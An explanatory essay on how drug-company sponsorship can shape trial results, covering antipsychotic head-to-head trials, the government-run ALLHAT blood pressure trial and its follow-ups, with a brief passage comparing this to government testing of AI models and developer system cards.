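# Publicly funded drug trials that contradicted industry claims, and whether state testing of AI models can do the same

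## How comparisons are funded, and how a sponsor can shape the result

Governments pay for some clinical trials, and a few have tested a heavily promoted new drug against an older, cheaper one. The best known are ALLHAT, a trial of blood pressure drugs, and CATIE, a trial of drugs for schizophrenia. In both, an old drug did better than company-funded studies and marketing had led many doctors to expect. Governments have more recently begun to test AI models. The companies that build these models publish their own safety findings, much as drug companies publish trials of their own drugs, so state testing might provide the same kind of outside check.

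A head-to-head trial compares active treatments with each other, not with a placebo (a dummy treatment). A public trial is one that a government body mainly pays for and directs, even if companies donate drugs or some of the money. The industry-favoured ranking is the order of treatments, from best to worst, that company-funded studies and marketing supported before a public trial reported its results. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patient gets which treatment. In a double-blind trial, neither the patient nor the doctor knows which treatment the patient is getting.

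### When the winner depends on who paid

First-generation antipsychotics, such as haloperidol and perphenazine, are the older drugs for schizophrenia and often cause stiffness, tremor and other movement problems. Second-generation antipsychotics, such as olanzapine, risperidone and quetiapine, cause fewer of these problems and mostly reached the market in the 1990s. Their makers then ran trials comparing them head to head. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) collected these trials and found that the winner depended on which company had paid for the trial.

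Eli Lilly makes olanzapine and Janssen makes risperidone. Lilly funded five trials comparing the two, and olanzapine won all five. Janssen funded four, and risperidone won three, according to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, by Heres and colleagues, describes a circle of three drugs in its title, but none of the drug pairs it breaks down by sponsor includes quetiapine. The reversals within pairs are still puzzling, because the drugs were the same whichever company funded the trial.

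The reviewers searched the medical database MEDLINE and some conference proceedings and found 42 reports of head-to-head trials. Companies had put money into 33 of them. The reviewers excluded one whose funder was not involved with the data and two that had no abstract, which left 30. They replaced the drug names in each abstract with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and the doses with an x. A psychiatrist and an internist who didn't know the funders then scored each abstract from 1 to 6 according to which drug it favoured. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30, and the two raters always agreed on the winner. If sponsors' drugs won half the time, 27 or more wins out of 30 would happen about four times in a million.

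That figure is based on how abstracts were worded rather than on how patients fared. The scale also had no midpoint. Scores of 3 and 4 both meant that the drugs were about equal, with minor points for one side or the other, so a near-draw with a flattering write-up counted as a win. Heres and colleagues acknowledge that the only posters they saw came from conferences that members of their group attended. They also could not prove that any flaw they found had changed a result, which would require rerunning the trial without the flaw. They thought most of the problems were subtle and did not accuse the companies of trying to mislead.

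They also praised company trials, which often had better randomisation, data handling and auditing than the alternatives. The nine trials without company money were small, with 9 to 113 patients in each group.

*Relationship between drug company funding and outcomes of clinical psychiatric research* also shows this pattern in psychiatric drug studies from 1992 and 2002. Outcomes favoured the drug in 78 percent of studies sponsored by its maker, 48 percent of those with no industry sponsor, and 28 percent of those sponsored by a competitor.

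### Choices that tilt a result without false data

Two of the reviewers, who did know who the sponsors were, read the full reports and listed decisions that could have helped the sponsor's drug, none of which involved making up data.

The most obvious way a sponsor can shape the result is by choosing the rival drug's dose. By the mid-1990s, several studies had put the best range for risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day, with more movement problems and no extra benefit above that. Janssen, which made risperidone, used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials. Competitors consistently used higher doses in theirs, and some allowed up to 12 mg. A patient on 12 mg will tend to look stiff and over-medicated, and an honest rater will record that. A sponsor can also give too little of the rival drug. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg when 20 mg was the most effective dose.

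The speed of dose increase matters most in short trials. Doctors have to raise risperidone and clozapine step by step, whereas a patient can start olanzapine at a full dose. If the trial ends after a few weeks, one group has spent more of that time on a working dose. (The bias can also run the other way, because fast increases bring on more side effects.)

Admission rules are harder for a reader to see. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when trials compared newer drugs with it, so some of the available patients had already tried it without improving. If a trial admitted those patients, its risperidone group could include people already known to do badly on the drug. Excluding them made the group easier to treat with risperidone. Reports seldom said whether such patients had been admitted.

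Of the statistical choices, Heres and colleagues object most to generous margins in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. In two of the trials, the new drug could pass even if its true effect might be only slightly more than 60 percent of the older drug's. For example, if the older drug lowered a symptom score by 20 points, a new drug that might lower it by little more than 12 could count as "not inferior".

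A sponsor can also shape how the results are written up. In the abstract of one trial of quetiapine against risperidone, the authors described the difference in movement problems in detail because it favoured the sponsor's drug, but mentioned the side effects that went against it without giving levels of statistical significance. Even if every statement in an abstract is true, a busy doctor who reads nothing else can still get the wrong impression of how the drugs compare.

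Publishing the same trial more than once can make its result seem better supported than it is. One trial of ziprasidone against risperidone appeared at conferences under different first authors, and a reader could easily have taken it for two independent studies. In *An analysis of the effect of funding source in randomized clinical trials* (2004), Montgomery, Byerly and colleagues name redundant trials, trial design and the sponsor's control of the data analysis as ways for bias to enter.

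### Whether the numbers themselves move

Pooled data suggest that company trials can still be informative. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (Leucht and colleagues, 2009) combined 78 blinded trials with 13,558 participants, most of them company-funded. It ignored the abstracts and used the same measure from each trial, the change on a standard symptom scale called PANSS. The drugs no longer beat one another in a circle. Olanzapine beat risperidone by 1.9 points, risperidone beat quetiapine by 3.2, and olanzapine beat quetiapine by 3.7. Leaving out the company trials did not change the results. The maker of aripiprazole also sponsored two trials in which olanzapine did better than its own drug.

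Davis, Chen and Glick (2008), in *Issues that May Determine the Outcome of Antipsychotic Trials*, similarly found that sponsorship had no detectable influence on measured efficacy in 124 trials comparing second-generation with first-generation drugs. However, *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, a separate review, cites Davis's group as saying that industry had supported almost all the trials in one of the group's meta-analyses. This weakens the finding, because a sponsor's influence would be hard to detect with so few other trials for comparison.

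Pooling trials also cannot correct for a poorly chosen dose. Most trials of clozapine in the Leucht analysis used low doses, and overall clozapine did no better than risperidone. In the two trials where the average dose exceeded 400 mg a day, it did 6.6 points better. Two trials are little evidence, and a regression across all the studies found no general effect of dose, though such regressions are weak tests.

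*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) is the best attempt to isolate the sponsor's effect. It compares trials of the same pairs of drugs under different funders. For instance, Wyeth paid for fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in one of the three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49 percent more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its maker was involved.

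The design features Oostrom could measure, including dose, trial length, and the patients' age and severity of illness, explained about 4 percent of the gap, with a wide margin of error. Unpublished trials explained roughly 50 to 90 percent, under assumptions she admits are strong. Companies were more likely to publish a trial when their drug had done well. The gap also shrank after 2005, when leading journals began requiring investigators to register trials before enrolling patients.

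Her result comes mainly from antidepressant trials. For antipsychotics alone, the effect was not distinguishable from zero or from the effect for antidepressants. Overall, the evidence shows that sponsors can use these design choices to shape a result, but nobody has established how large the effect is on average. There is stronger evidence that sponsorship affects which trials are published and how their authors describe them.

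### Why companies and public payers want different tests

To approve a drug, a regulator has to know whether it works, and placebo trials can show that. Doctors choosing between two drugs need to know which works better, but US law does not generally require companies to test this. Oostrom notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends comparing new antidepressants with current standard treatment as well as placebo, but a new drug need not beat the old one to get approval.

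Using a placebo also has a scientific justification. If a new drug and an old one tie, both may have worked in those patients or neither may have, and a placebo group shows which. Placebo trials are also much smaller, because the number of patients a trial needs rises with the inverse square of the difference it is trying to detect. By Leucht and colleagues' figures, second-generation antipsychotics beat placebo by about 0.51 standard deviations on average, while the gap between olanzapine and risperidone is 0.11. Telling those two drugs apart therefore takes more than twenty times as many patients as telling one of them from a placebo.

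When companies pay for head-to-head trials, they usually pay alone. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (Lathyris, Patsopoulos and colleagues, 2010) examined 577 registered trials involving fifteen large companies and found that 82 percent had a single industry sponsor. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues, 2015) examined 319 head-to-head trials published in 2011, each with at least 100 participants. Companies had funded 182 of them, which enrolled 82 percent of the patients. Two companies jointly funded a comparison of their own drugs in only three trials. Of the 57 company-funded trials designed to show non-inferiority or equivalence, 55 succeeded.

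Flacco and colleagues do not claim to know why company-funded trials tend to favor the sponsor's drug. Companies may run better trials, test drugs they already have reason to think will succeed, choose weak comparators, or leave unfavorable results unpublished. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A company takes a risk when it pays to test its new drug against a cheap generic, because a tie would show that the new drug is not worth the extra money. Companies still run such comparisons. The 124 trials that Davis and colleagues pooled all compared newer antipsychotics with older ones. Some researchers suspected that the newer drugs owed their advantage to a poor choice of older drug, to its dose, or to the lack of medicines that prevent movement problems.

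A public payer can save money when a trial shows that an older, cheaper drug works as well as a newer one. Second-generation antipsychotics cost the United States $11.7 billion in 2005. Oostrom puts the average late-stage trial at $35 million, about 0.3 percent of that sum. Even a trial that cost many times more could pay for itself if doctors acted on the result and moved a modest share of patients to an older drug. Public money does not guarantee a fair design, however. Heres and colleagues pointed out that independent investigators can also choose the wrong doses or patients, and they doubted that governments would ever pay for all the trials psychiatry needed.

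### Reading a trial's numbers

Most arguments over public trials depend on a few statistical ideas, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a health ministry randomly assigns 2,000 people at risk of stroke, half to an old, cheap drug and half to a new one, and follows them for five years. Before starting, the investigators choose one result as the main test, called the primary outcome. Here it is a stroke within five years. Heart attacks, side effects and anything else they record are secondary outcomes. Choosing the main test in advance stops anyone from picking the most flattering result later.

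At the end, 100 people on the old drug and 90 on the new one have had a stroke. The relative risk is 9 percent divided by 10 percent, or 0.90, where 1 would mean no difference. Investigators often report a hazard ratio instead, which compares how fast events occur and so uses their timing. A sales representative could truthfully call this result a 10 percent reduction in risk, which here means one fewer stroke per hundred people over five years.

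Chance could easily produce a gap of ten strokes. The 95 percent confidence interval shows how far chance might have moved the estimate. If investigators repeated the trial many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. Here the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with a new drug that prevents almost a third of strokes or one that causes 18 percent more. Because the interval includes 1, the investigators will report "no significant difference", which does not mean that the drugs are equal.

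Power is the chance that a trial will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. If the true rates are 10 and 9 percent, this trial has about 12 percent power. To reach the usual 80 percent, the ministry would need about 13,500 people in each group.

A claim that one drug is as good as another needs a margin. Suppose the investigators agreed beforehand to call the new drug non-inferior if they could rule out a relative risk above 1.25. The upper limit is 1.18, so it passes. With a margin of 1.10, it would fail on the same data. The ministry, however, wants to know whether it can safely go on buying the old drug, which means comparing the old drug with the new one. The relative risk is then 1.11, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.46, so the old drug fails even with the 1.25 margin, although both comparisons use the same 190 strokes.

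Adding two more new drugs creates another difficulty, because investigators then have six pairs to compare. If all four drugs are identical, and each test carries the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false "significant" difference is about one in five. A simple correction divides the 5 percent by six, so each pair needs stronger evidence. This lowers statistical power, so a trial with many groups can easily end in "no significant difference" because it had too few patients.

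A statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. The 1.9-point difference between olanzapine and risperidone was significant because the comparison included 2,404 patients, and Leucht and colleagues doubted that it meant much in the clinic.

### From drug claims to AI safety claims

A state evaluator is a government body that tests AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers often release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. A developer-reported finding is a result about a model's abilities or safety reported by the company that built it, in a system card or elsewhere. The developer chooses the tests, the wording and the amount of elicitation, which is the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompting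 and computing budget. Too little elicitation makes a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is, just as too low a dose makes a drug look less effective than it is.

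## Blood pressure drugs: ALLHAT and the trials that tested its result

Diuretics fell from 56 percent of US prescriptions for high blood pressure in 1982 to 27 percent in 1992. Doctors had moved patients onto newer drugs that cost several times as much, before any large trial had shown that those drugs prevented more heart attacks or strokes. Furberg, Wright and colleagues (2002) give these figures in *Major Outcomes in High-Risk Hypertensive Patients Randomized to Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitor*, the main ALLHAT paper, and estimate that the US health system would have saved $3.1 billion if doctors had kept to the 1982 prescribing pattern.

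### Why doctors expected the newer drugs to win

Thiazide-type diuretics lower blood pressure by making the kidneys pass more salt and water. ALLHAT compared one of them, chlorthalidone, with a drug from each of three newer classes. Amlodipine is a calcium channel blocker, which relaxes the muscle in artery walls. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, which makes the body produce less of a hormone that narrows the arteries. Doxazosin is an alpha-blocker, which blocks nerve signals that tighten blood vessels.

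The industry favoured ranking the newer drug classes first, for reasonable reasons that Vidt (2003), an ALLHAT investigator, reviews in *Diuretics are still the preferred initial drugs for high blood pressure*. Diuretics raise cholesterol and blood sugar, which calcium channel blockers do not, so in theory diuretics should leave patients more prone to coronary disease. ACE inhibitors had already helped patients with heart failure or recovering from heart attacks, and they slowed kidney disease in people with diabetes.

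Companies also had placebo trials showing that ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers prevent cardiovascular events. But diuretics had beaten placebo too, so those trials didn't show which class was better. The question was worth settling because the prices differed so much. In 2002, according to Vidt, 100 tablets cost $15.95 for generic chlorthalidone, about $100 for either of two brands of lisinopril, and $145.13 for Norvasc, Pfizer's brand of amlodipine.

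### How the trial worked

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the US National Institutes of Health, began ALLHAT in 1994. It was the largest trial of blood pressure treatments, according to NHLBI's *Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial (ALLHAT)*. By January 1998, investigators at 623 centres in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands had enrolled 42,418 people. Of these, 9,061 received doxazosin. The other 33,357 were in the three arms that continued until the trial ended in March 2002: 15,255 on chlorthalidone, 9,048 on amlodipine and 9,054 on lisinopril.

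Every participant was at least 55 and had high blood pressure and at least one other risk factor for heart disease, such as diabetes, smoking or an earlier stroke. The investigators excluded people with symptomatic heart failure. The average age was 67. Almost half the participants were women, 35 percent were black and 36 percent had diabetes. Nine in ten were already taking blood pressure drugs, which they stopped when they started the study drug.

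A computer assigned 1.7 patients to the diuretic for every one assigned to each of the other drugs, which included doxazosin until it was dropped from the trial. The diuretic group was larger because every planned comparison used it, so extra patients there made all the comparisons more precise. Vidt explains that the investigators didn't include a group taking beta-blockers, another older type of treatment, because it would have required 10,000 more patients.

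The trial was double-blind. The four drugs came in identical capsules, and doctors raised the dose in steps until blood pressure fell below 140/90. Chlorthalidone had only two doses, 12.5 and 25 mg a day, so its middle step was a sham increase. If the highest dose was not enough, doctors could add atenolol, clonidine or reserpine, and then hydralazine, all older drugs from outside the four classes being compared. They could also add a diuretic, calcium channel blocker or ACE inhibitor if the patient's condition called for it, but the protocol discouraged this.

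The primary outcome was death from coronary heart disease or a nonfatal heart attack. The secondary outcomes included death from any cause, stroke, and combined cardiovascular disease, which covered coronary disease, stroke, heart failure, angina and blocked leg arteries. Local doctors reported the events. A central committee rechecked a sample and agreed with them on 90 percent of primary events, 84 percent of strokes and 85 percent of hospital admissions for heart failure. Agreement was similar in every treatment group.

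The trial had 83 percent power to detect a 16 percent reduction in the primary outcome. The investigators analysed all patients in their randomly assigned groups, even those who later changed drugs. This preserves the randomisation but tends to hide real differences when many patients switch.

### Stopping the doxazosin arm

An independent board regularly reviewed the accumulating results. In January 2000 it recommended ending the doxazosin arm, and the director of NHLBI agreed. By then the typical patient had been in the trial for 3.3 years.

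Doxazosin was no worse than chlorthalidone on the primary outcome, with a relative risk of 1.03 (95 percent confidence interval 0.90 to 1.17). But 8.13 percent of the doxazosin group developed heart failure within four years, against 4.45 percent of the chlorthalidone group (relative risk 2.04). That is about one extra case for every 27 patients. Combined cardiovascular disease was also 25 percent more common with doxazosin. *Major Cardiovascular Events in Hypertensive Patients Randomized to Doxazosin vs Chlorthalidone* (2000) reported that even if doxazosin had cut heart attacks by 16 percent from then on, the trial would have had only a 1 percent chance of showing a significant benefit by its planned end.

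Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two figures in a reading, was 2 to 3 mm Hg higher in patients on doxazosin. The investigators estimated from earlier trials that a 3 mm Hg gap could raise the risk of heart failure by 10 to 20 percent, far less than a doubling. They accepted that the same gap could explain much of the difference in strokes and angina.

Two other explanations for the gap in heart failure have since been proposed. Both are plausible, but neither accounts for all of it. *Cardiovascular adverse effects of common non-oncologic medications*, a later review, mentions that doctors may have mistaken drug-induced swelling for heart failure, or that stopping patients' earlier drugs may have exposed heart failure that those drugs were controlling. *Doxazosin GITS (gastrointestinal therapeutic system) is an actor to consider* also raises the withdrawal of earlier diuretics. Mistaken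 diagnoses should be rarer in cases serious enough to cause hospitalization or death, yet the relative risk for those cases was still 1.83. If withdrawal were the full explanation, the gap should have stopped growing once patients had settled on their new drug. Most of it opened in the first year, but it kept widening afterwards.

The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether doxazosin had caused heart failure or had only prevented less of it than the comparison drug. Jeffrey Cutler, the NHLBI official in charge of the project, said in the institute's alert to doctors, National Library of Medicine's *NHLBI Stops Part of Study*, "We cannot conclude that the drug was harmful." The alert advised patients on an alpha-blocker to see their doctor and not simply stop taking it.

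### What the remaining three arms showed

The other arms continued for an average of 4.9 years per patient. The table gives the main results from Furberg and colleagues. The rates are the percentage of patients who had each event within six years, and the relative risks compare each newer drug with chlorthalidone.

| Outcome | Chlorthalidone | Amlodipine | Lisinopril | Relative risk, amlodipine | Relative risk, lisinopril |
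|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary death or nonfatal heart attack (primary) | 11.5 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 0.98 (0.90–1.07) | 0.99 (0.91–1.08) |
| Death from any cause | 17.3 | 16.8 | 17.2 | 0.96 (0.89–1.02) | 1.00 (0.94–1.08) |
| Stroke | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 0.93 (0.82–1.06) | 1.15 (1.02–1.30) |
| Heart failure, all cases | 7.7 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 1.38 (1.25–1.52) | 1.19 (1.07–1.31) |
| Heart failure, hospitalised or fatal | 6.5 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 1.35 (1.21–1.50) | 1.10 (0.98–1.23) |
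| Combined cardiovascular disease | 30.9 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 1.04 (0.99–1.09) | 1.10 (1.05–1.16) |

The three drugs had nearly the same results on the primary outcome. This tie is much more informative than the one in the previous section's invented stroke example, because it is based on 2,956 events rather than 190. If we reverse the comparison, as in that example, chlorthalidone's relative risk against amlodipine is 1.02, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.11. The investigators planned to test for superiority and set no non-inferiority margin, but the data are hard to reconcile with chlorthalidone causing over about 11 percent more heart attacks and coronary deaths than amlodipine.

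Furberg and colleagues concluded that thiazide-type diuretics are "superior in preventing 1 or more major forms of CVD" (cardiovascular disease) and should be the first drugs doctors try. Their claim of superiority depends entirely on secondary outcomes.

Heart failure on amlodipine is the clearest of these. The rate was 10.2 percent, against 7.7 percent on the diuretic, which is one extra case for every 40 patients treated for six years. INSIGHT, an earlier trial of another calcium channel blocker, also found more heart failure than on a diuretic, at about twice the rate. Some of the milder diagnoses may be doubtful, because amlodipine can itself make the ankles swell and a diuretic drains fluid, but the relative risk hardly changes when only hospitalised and fatal cases are counted. Neither deaths from heart failure nor deaths overall differed significantly between the two drugs.

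The case against lisinopril is broader but less secure. Patients taking it had 19 percent more heart failure, a surprising result for a class of drug that doctors use to treat heart failure. The excess falls to 10 percent for cases that led to hospitalization or death, and the confidence interval for the relative risk includes 1. Much of the excess therefore comes from patients whom doctors treated outside hospital.

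Stroke needs a closer look because the result is so near the line. The investigators had planned three comparisons with the diuretic, so they had set a stricter threshold than usual. An estimate had to lie 2.37 standard errors from "no difference", where the ordinary 5 percent test requires 1.96. (A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance.) The published intervals use the ordinary 1.96. To widen one to the stricter standard, the paper gives a rule: multiply the upper limit, and divide the lower limit, by

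RR^(0.41/Z)

where RR is the relative risk, Z is the number of standard errors between the estimate and no difference, and 0.41 is 2.37 minus 1.96. For stroke on lisinopril, RR is 1.15 and Z is 2.31, so the factor is 1.15^(0.41/2.31), or about 1.025. The lower limit falls from 1.02 to 0.995 and the upper limit rises from 1.30 to 1.33. The interval now just includes 1. By the trial's own stricter threshold, the stroke difference is not significant.

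Even that threshold adjusts only for the number of drugs, not the number of outcomes. The paper's main results cover 14 outcomes for each of two newer drugs, which makes 28 comparisons. Dividing the usual 5 percent significance level by 28 would require a Z of about 3.1. Heart failure on amlodipine passes easily at 6.29. On lisinopril, combined cardiovascular disease (3.78) and all heart failure (3.33) also pass, but stroke (2.31) and angina (2.59) do not. This correction is stricter than necessary because many of the outcomes overlap, but it gives a fair idea of which findings were most likely to hold up.

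### The objections to the design

Critics soon said that the investigators had claimed too much. Pink Sheet's *ALLHAT Results Contradict Other Hypertension Trials* (2003) reported that two former ALLHAT investigators disputed the conclusion that diuretics were more effective. Another critic, Michael Weber of the Health Science Center in Brooklyn, later told the New York Times that government agencies had claimed more than the data supported.

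Some critics objected that the groups' blood pressures differed. After a year, average systolic pressure was 3.1 mm Hg higher on lisinopril than on chlorthalidone, and after five years it was still 2 mm Hg higher. If that difference explains the extra strokes on lisinopril, chlorthalidone may offer no protection beyond lowering blood pressure, and a doctor who lowered pressure equally well with lisinopril might prevent as many strokes.

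Furberg and colleagues tried to adjust statistically for the difference in blood pressure, but the relative risk of stroke fell only from 1.15 to 1.12. They admitted that this kind of adjustment is weak, since a few clinic readings are a poor record of a person's blood pressure over several years. They also estimated from earlier trials that a gap of 2 to 3 mm Hg might raise strokes by 6 to 12 percent, which could account for much of the 15 percent increase they saw. So the critics have a good point about stroke on lisinopril, but a much weaker one about heart failure on amlodipine, where systolic pressure was only 0.8 mm Hg higher than on the diuretic after five years and diastolic pressure was lower.

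The add-on drugs made this problem worse. When an ACE inhibitor is not enough, doctors usually add a diuretic or a calcium channel blocker. The protocol offered atenolol, clonidine or reserpine first, because the trial was already testing diuretics and calcium channel blockers. Furberg and colleagues conceded that this gave the lisinopril group "a somewhat artificial regimen" and may have contributed to its higher blood pressure. They replied that average pressure was still well below 140/90 in every group.

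That reply does not fully meet the objection, since small differences below 140/90 can still matter. But the rules were not absolute, and by the fifth year about 24 percent of the lisinopril patients seen at clinics were taking a diuretic, either with an ACE inhibitor or in place of one. This would have made the groups look more alike, so it may have hidden part of any true advantage for the diuretic. ALLHAT is best read as a comparison of ways to start treatment under a particular set of rules, not of the best combinations a doctor could build around each drug.

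The stroke result differed by race. The relative risk of stroke on lisinopril was 1.40 among black patients (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.68) and 1.00 among all other patients (0.85 to 1.17). The investigators had planned this comparison in advance, and a test for a difference between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.01. The overall figure of 1.15 averages the two results, so it would have been lower in a trial with fewer black patients.

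Lisinopril also lowered black patients' blood pressure by 4 mm Hg less than chlorthalidone did, which agrees with many earlier reports about ACE inhibitors. The investigators estimated that this gap should have produced 13 to 16 percent more strokes, but the trial found 40 percent more. Chance may have exaggerated the difference, as it often does in subgroups. Angioedema, a rare but dangerous swelling of the face and throat, occurred in 0.7 percent of black patients on lisinopril and almost none on chlorthalidone. ALLHAT therefore gives good reason not to start black patients on an ACE inhibitor alone, but it provides no evidence of a difference in stroke for other patients.

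Many doctors worried most about diabetes in patients taking the diuretic, chlorthalidone. Among participants without diabetes at the start, 11.6 percent of those on chlorthalidone had blood sugar in the diabetic range four years later, compared with 9.8 percent on amlodipine and 8.1 percent on lisinopril. That is about one extra case for every 29 people taking chlorthalidone instead of lisinopril. Low potassium was also more common, at 8.5 percent on chlorthalidone and 0.8 percent on lisinopril.

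Furberg and colleagues answered that these changes had not led to more heart attacks or deaths. They were right, and this is important evidence against the theory that diuretics would cancel their benefits by raising blood sugar and cholesterol. But diabetes can take many years to damage arteries, and patients were in the trial for less than five years on average. The diabetes figures also come from only about 40 percent of the people who could have been counted, because many had no fasting blood test at four years. Vidt, who supported the trial's main conclusion, thought further trials were needed to settle whether delaying diabetes saves lives in older patients. The long follow-up has since partly answered this question.

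### Pfizer's money and the investigators' ties

ALLHAT was a public trial, but companies helped pay for it. Pfizer gave money and supplied its drugs amlodipine and doxazosin. AstraZeneca donated lisinopril and atenolol, and Bristol-Myers Squibb donated pravastatin for a cholesterol study that about a quarter of the patients also joined.

The main paper does not say how much Pfizer gave. The American Prospect's *evidence fails* says that Pfizer paid $40 million so that the trial would include doxazosin. The whole trial cost $130 million, according to KFF Health News' *Use of Low-Cost Diuretics To Treat High Blood Pressure Did Not Increase*. If both figures are right, Pfizer paid nearly a third of the cost.

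The investigators had company ties as well. Twelve of the 13 steering committee members declared that they had consulted for drug companies, taken money or grants from them, or owned their shares. Eleven named Pfizer. The only member with no ties was Cutler, the government's project officer.

These links are less troubling because the results did not favour Pfizer. NHLBI stopped one of the company's drugs, doxazosin, early, and the other did worse than a generic on heart failure. Pfizer could pay for a place in the trial, but NHLBI helped collect and analyse the data, took part in the decision to publish, and appointed the board that monitored the results. It is much harder for a sponsor to influence a trial when someone else holds the data and can publish without its permission.

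Government funding can also create bias. NHLBI had an interest in showing that cheap drugs were good enough, and Weber spoke of a feeling that the agenda was political and economic as well as scientific. The choice of add-on drugs is the best evidence for such a bias, although there was also a legitimate scientific reason for it. If every patient had been allowed to take a diuretic, the trial could not have compared diuretics with the other drugs.

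### Two trials that seemed to disagree

Within two months of the main ALLHAT paper, Australian researchers published a trial that, unlike ALLHAT, favored ACE inhibitors over diuretics. The Second Australian National Blood Pressure Study (ANBP2) compared the two drug classes in 6,083 people aged 65 to 84. Government bodies paid for much of it, with support from Merck, which sold the ACE inhibitor enalapril. Cardiovascular events or deaths were 11 percent less common in the ACE inhibitor group (hazard ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.00).

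That result is borderline significant, much like ALLHAT's stroke result. The Australian trial was also smaller, and patients and their doctors knew which drug was being taken, although the committee that judged the events did not. Doctors in the diuretic group mostly started with hydrochlorothiazide, a different thiazide diuretic from ALLHAT's. About 95 percent of the participants were white, which may explain part of the disagreement. Strokes were about equally common in the two drug groups, as they were among ALLHAT's nonblack patients, though in the Australian trial more of the strokes on ACE inhibitors were fatal. Together, the trials suggest that any general difference between ACE inhibitors and diuretics is small, and that its direction may depend on the patients and the outcomes counted.

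ACCOMPLISH, a Novartis-funded trial published in 2008, is a more serious challenge to ALLHAT's result. All 11,506 patients were assigned benazepril, an ACE inhibitor, with either amlodipine or the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide. Novartis sold benazepril and amlodipine together in a single pill. The investigators stopped the trial early, after an average of three years, because patients on the amlodipine combination were doing better. Major cardiovascular events occurred in 9.6 percent of them and 11.8 percent of patients on the diuretic combination (hazard ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.72 to 0.90).

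The difference is too large to dismiss because of who funded the trial. But ACCOMPLISH tested which drug to add to an ACE inhibitor, which ALLHAT did not. Its primary outcome also left out heart failure, the one condition on which amlodipine had clearly done worse in ALLHAT. Trials stopped early for benefit also tend to overstate that benefit. ACCOMPLISH is still a good reason to prefer amlodipine as the drug to add to an ACE inhibitor in high-risk patients, and it weakens the case for Furberg and colleagues' advice to include a diuretic in every combination if possible.

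Defenders of ALLHAT also argued that Novartis had tested the wrong diuretic. Chlorthalidone acts longer than hydrochlorothiazide and is stronger at the same dose. Many specialists believed it also prevented more heart attacks and strokes, but nobody had compared the two in a large trial.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs eventually compared chlorthalidone with hydrochlorothiazide directly, in a trial published in 2022. The trial enrolled 13,523 patients aged 65 or over who were already taking hydrochlorothiazide and assigned half of them to switch to chlorthalidone. After a median of 2.4 years, 10.4 percent of the chlorthalidone group and 10.0 percent of the hydrochlorothiazide group had had a major cardiovascular event or died of a cause other than cancer (hazard ratio 1.04, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.16). Low potassium was more common on chlorthalidone, at 6.0 percent against 4.4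 percent.

This makes it harder to attribute the ACCOMPLISH result to the choice of diuretic. It also makes ALLHAT more relevant to US practice, because most US doctors prescribe hydrochlorothiazide and had wondered whether a trial of chlorthalidone applied to them. However, all the patients had already been taking hydrochlorothiazide, and the follow-up was short, so the trial could have missed a modest advantage for either drug over ten or twenty years.

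### What happened to the patients afterwards

Researchers could keep following ALLHAT's patients cheaply by matching them to US death records and to claims on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people. Yamal, Martinez and colleagues (2023) followed 32,804 people this way for up to 23 years in *Mortality and Morbidity Among Individuals With Hypertension Receiving a Diuretic, ACE Inhibitor*. They left out the Canadian patients because they could not get full records for them.

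By the end of the follow-up, about 79 percent of the chlorthalidone and amlodipine groups and 80 percent of the lisinopril group had died. Death from cardiovascular disease, the main outcome, occurred in 23.7 percent of the chlorthalidone group, 21.6 percent of the amlodipine group and 23.8 percent of the lisinopril group. None of the differences from chlorthalidone was significant. After adjustment for patients' characteristics at the start, deaths from stroke were 19 percent more common in the lisinopril group than in the chlorthalidone group, but this difference was no longer significant once Yamal and colleagues allowed for the number of tests they had run.

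The excess of heart failure on amlodipine faded after the trial. The relative risk of hospitalised or fatal heart failure was 1.35 during the trial. In follow-up to 2006, the hazard ratio for heart failure was 1.12, and over the full 23 years it was 1.02. The later figures come from the patients with usable Medicare records, so the three numbers are not perfectly comparable, but the simplest explanation is that the excess lasted about as long as the difference in treatment.

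That difference did not last long. *Effects of Posttrial Antihypertensive Drugs on Morbidity and Mortality* (Du, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) examined prescriptions for 8,007 surviving participants. By 2007, about 68 percent of the people who had started on chlorthalidone were taking a diuretic, but so were 63 percent of the amlodipine group and 64 percent of the lisinopril group. Most people were taking several drugs. The long follow-up therefore can't show what 23 years on one drug would do.

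If the extra diabetes cases on chlorthalidone had done serious lasting harm, some of it should have appeared as extra cardiovascular deaths over the following two decades, even among people who had since changed drugs. No such excess appeared. The confidence intervals don't rule out a small harm, but the large one that critics feared looks unlikely.

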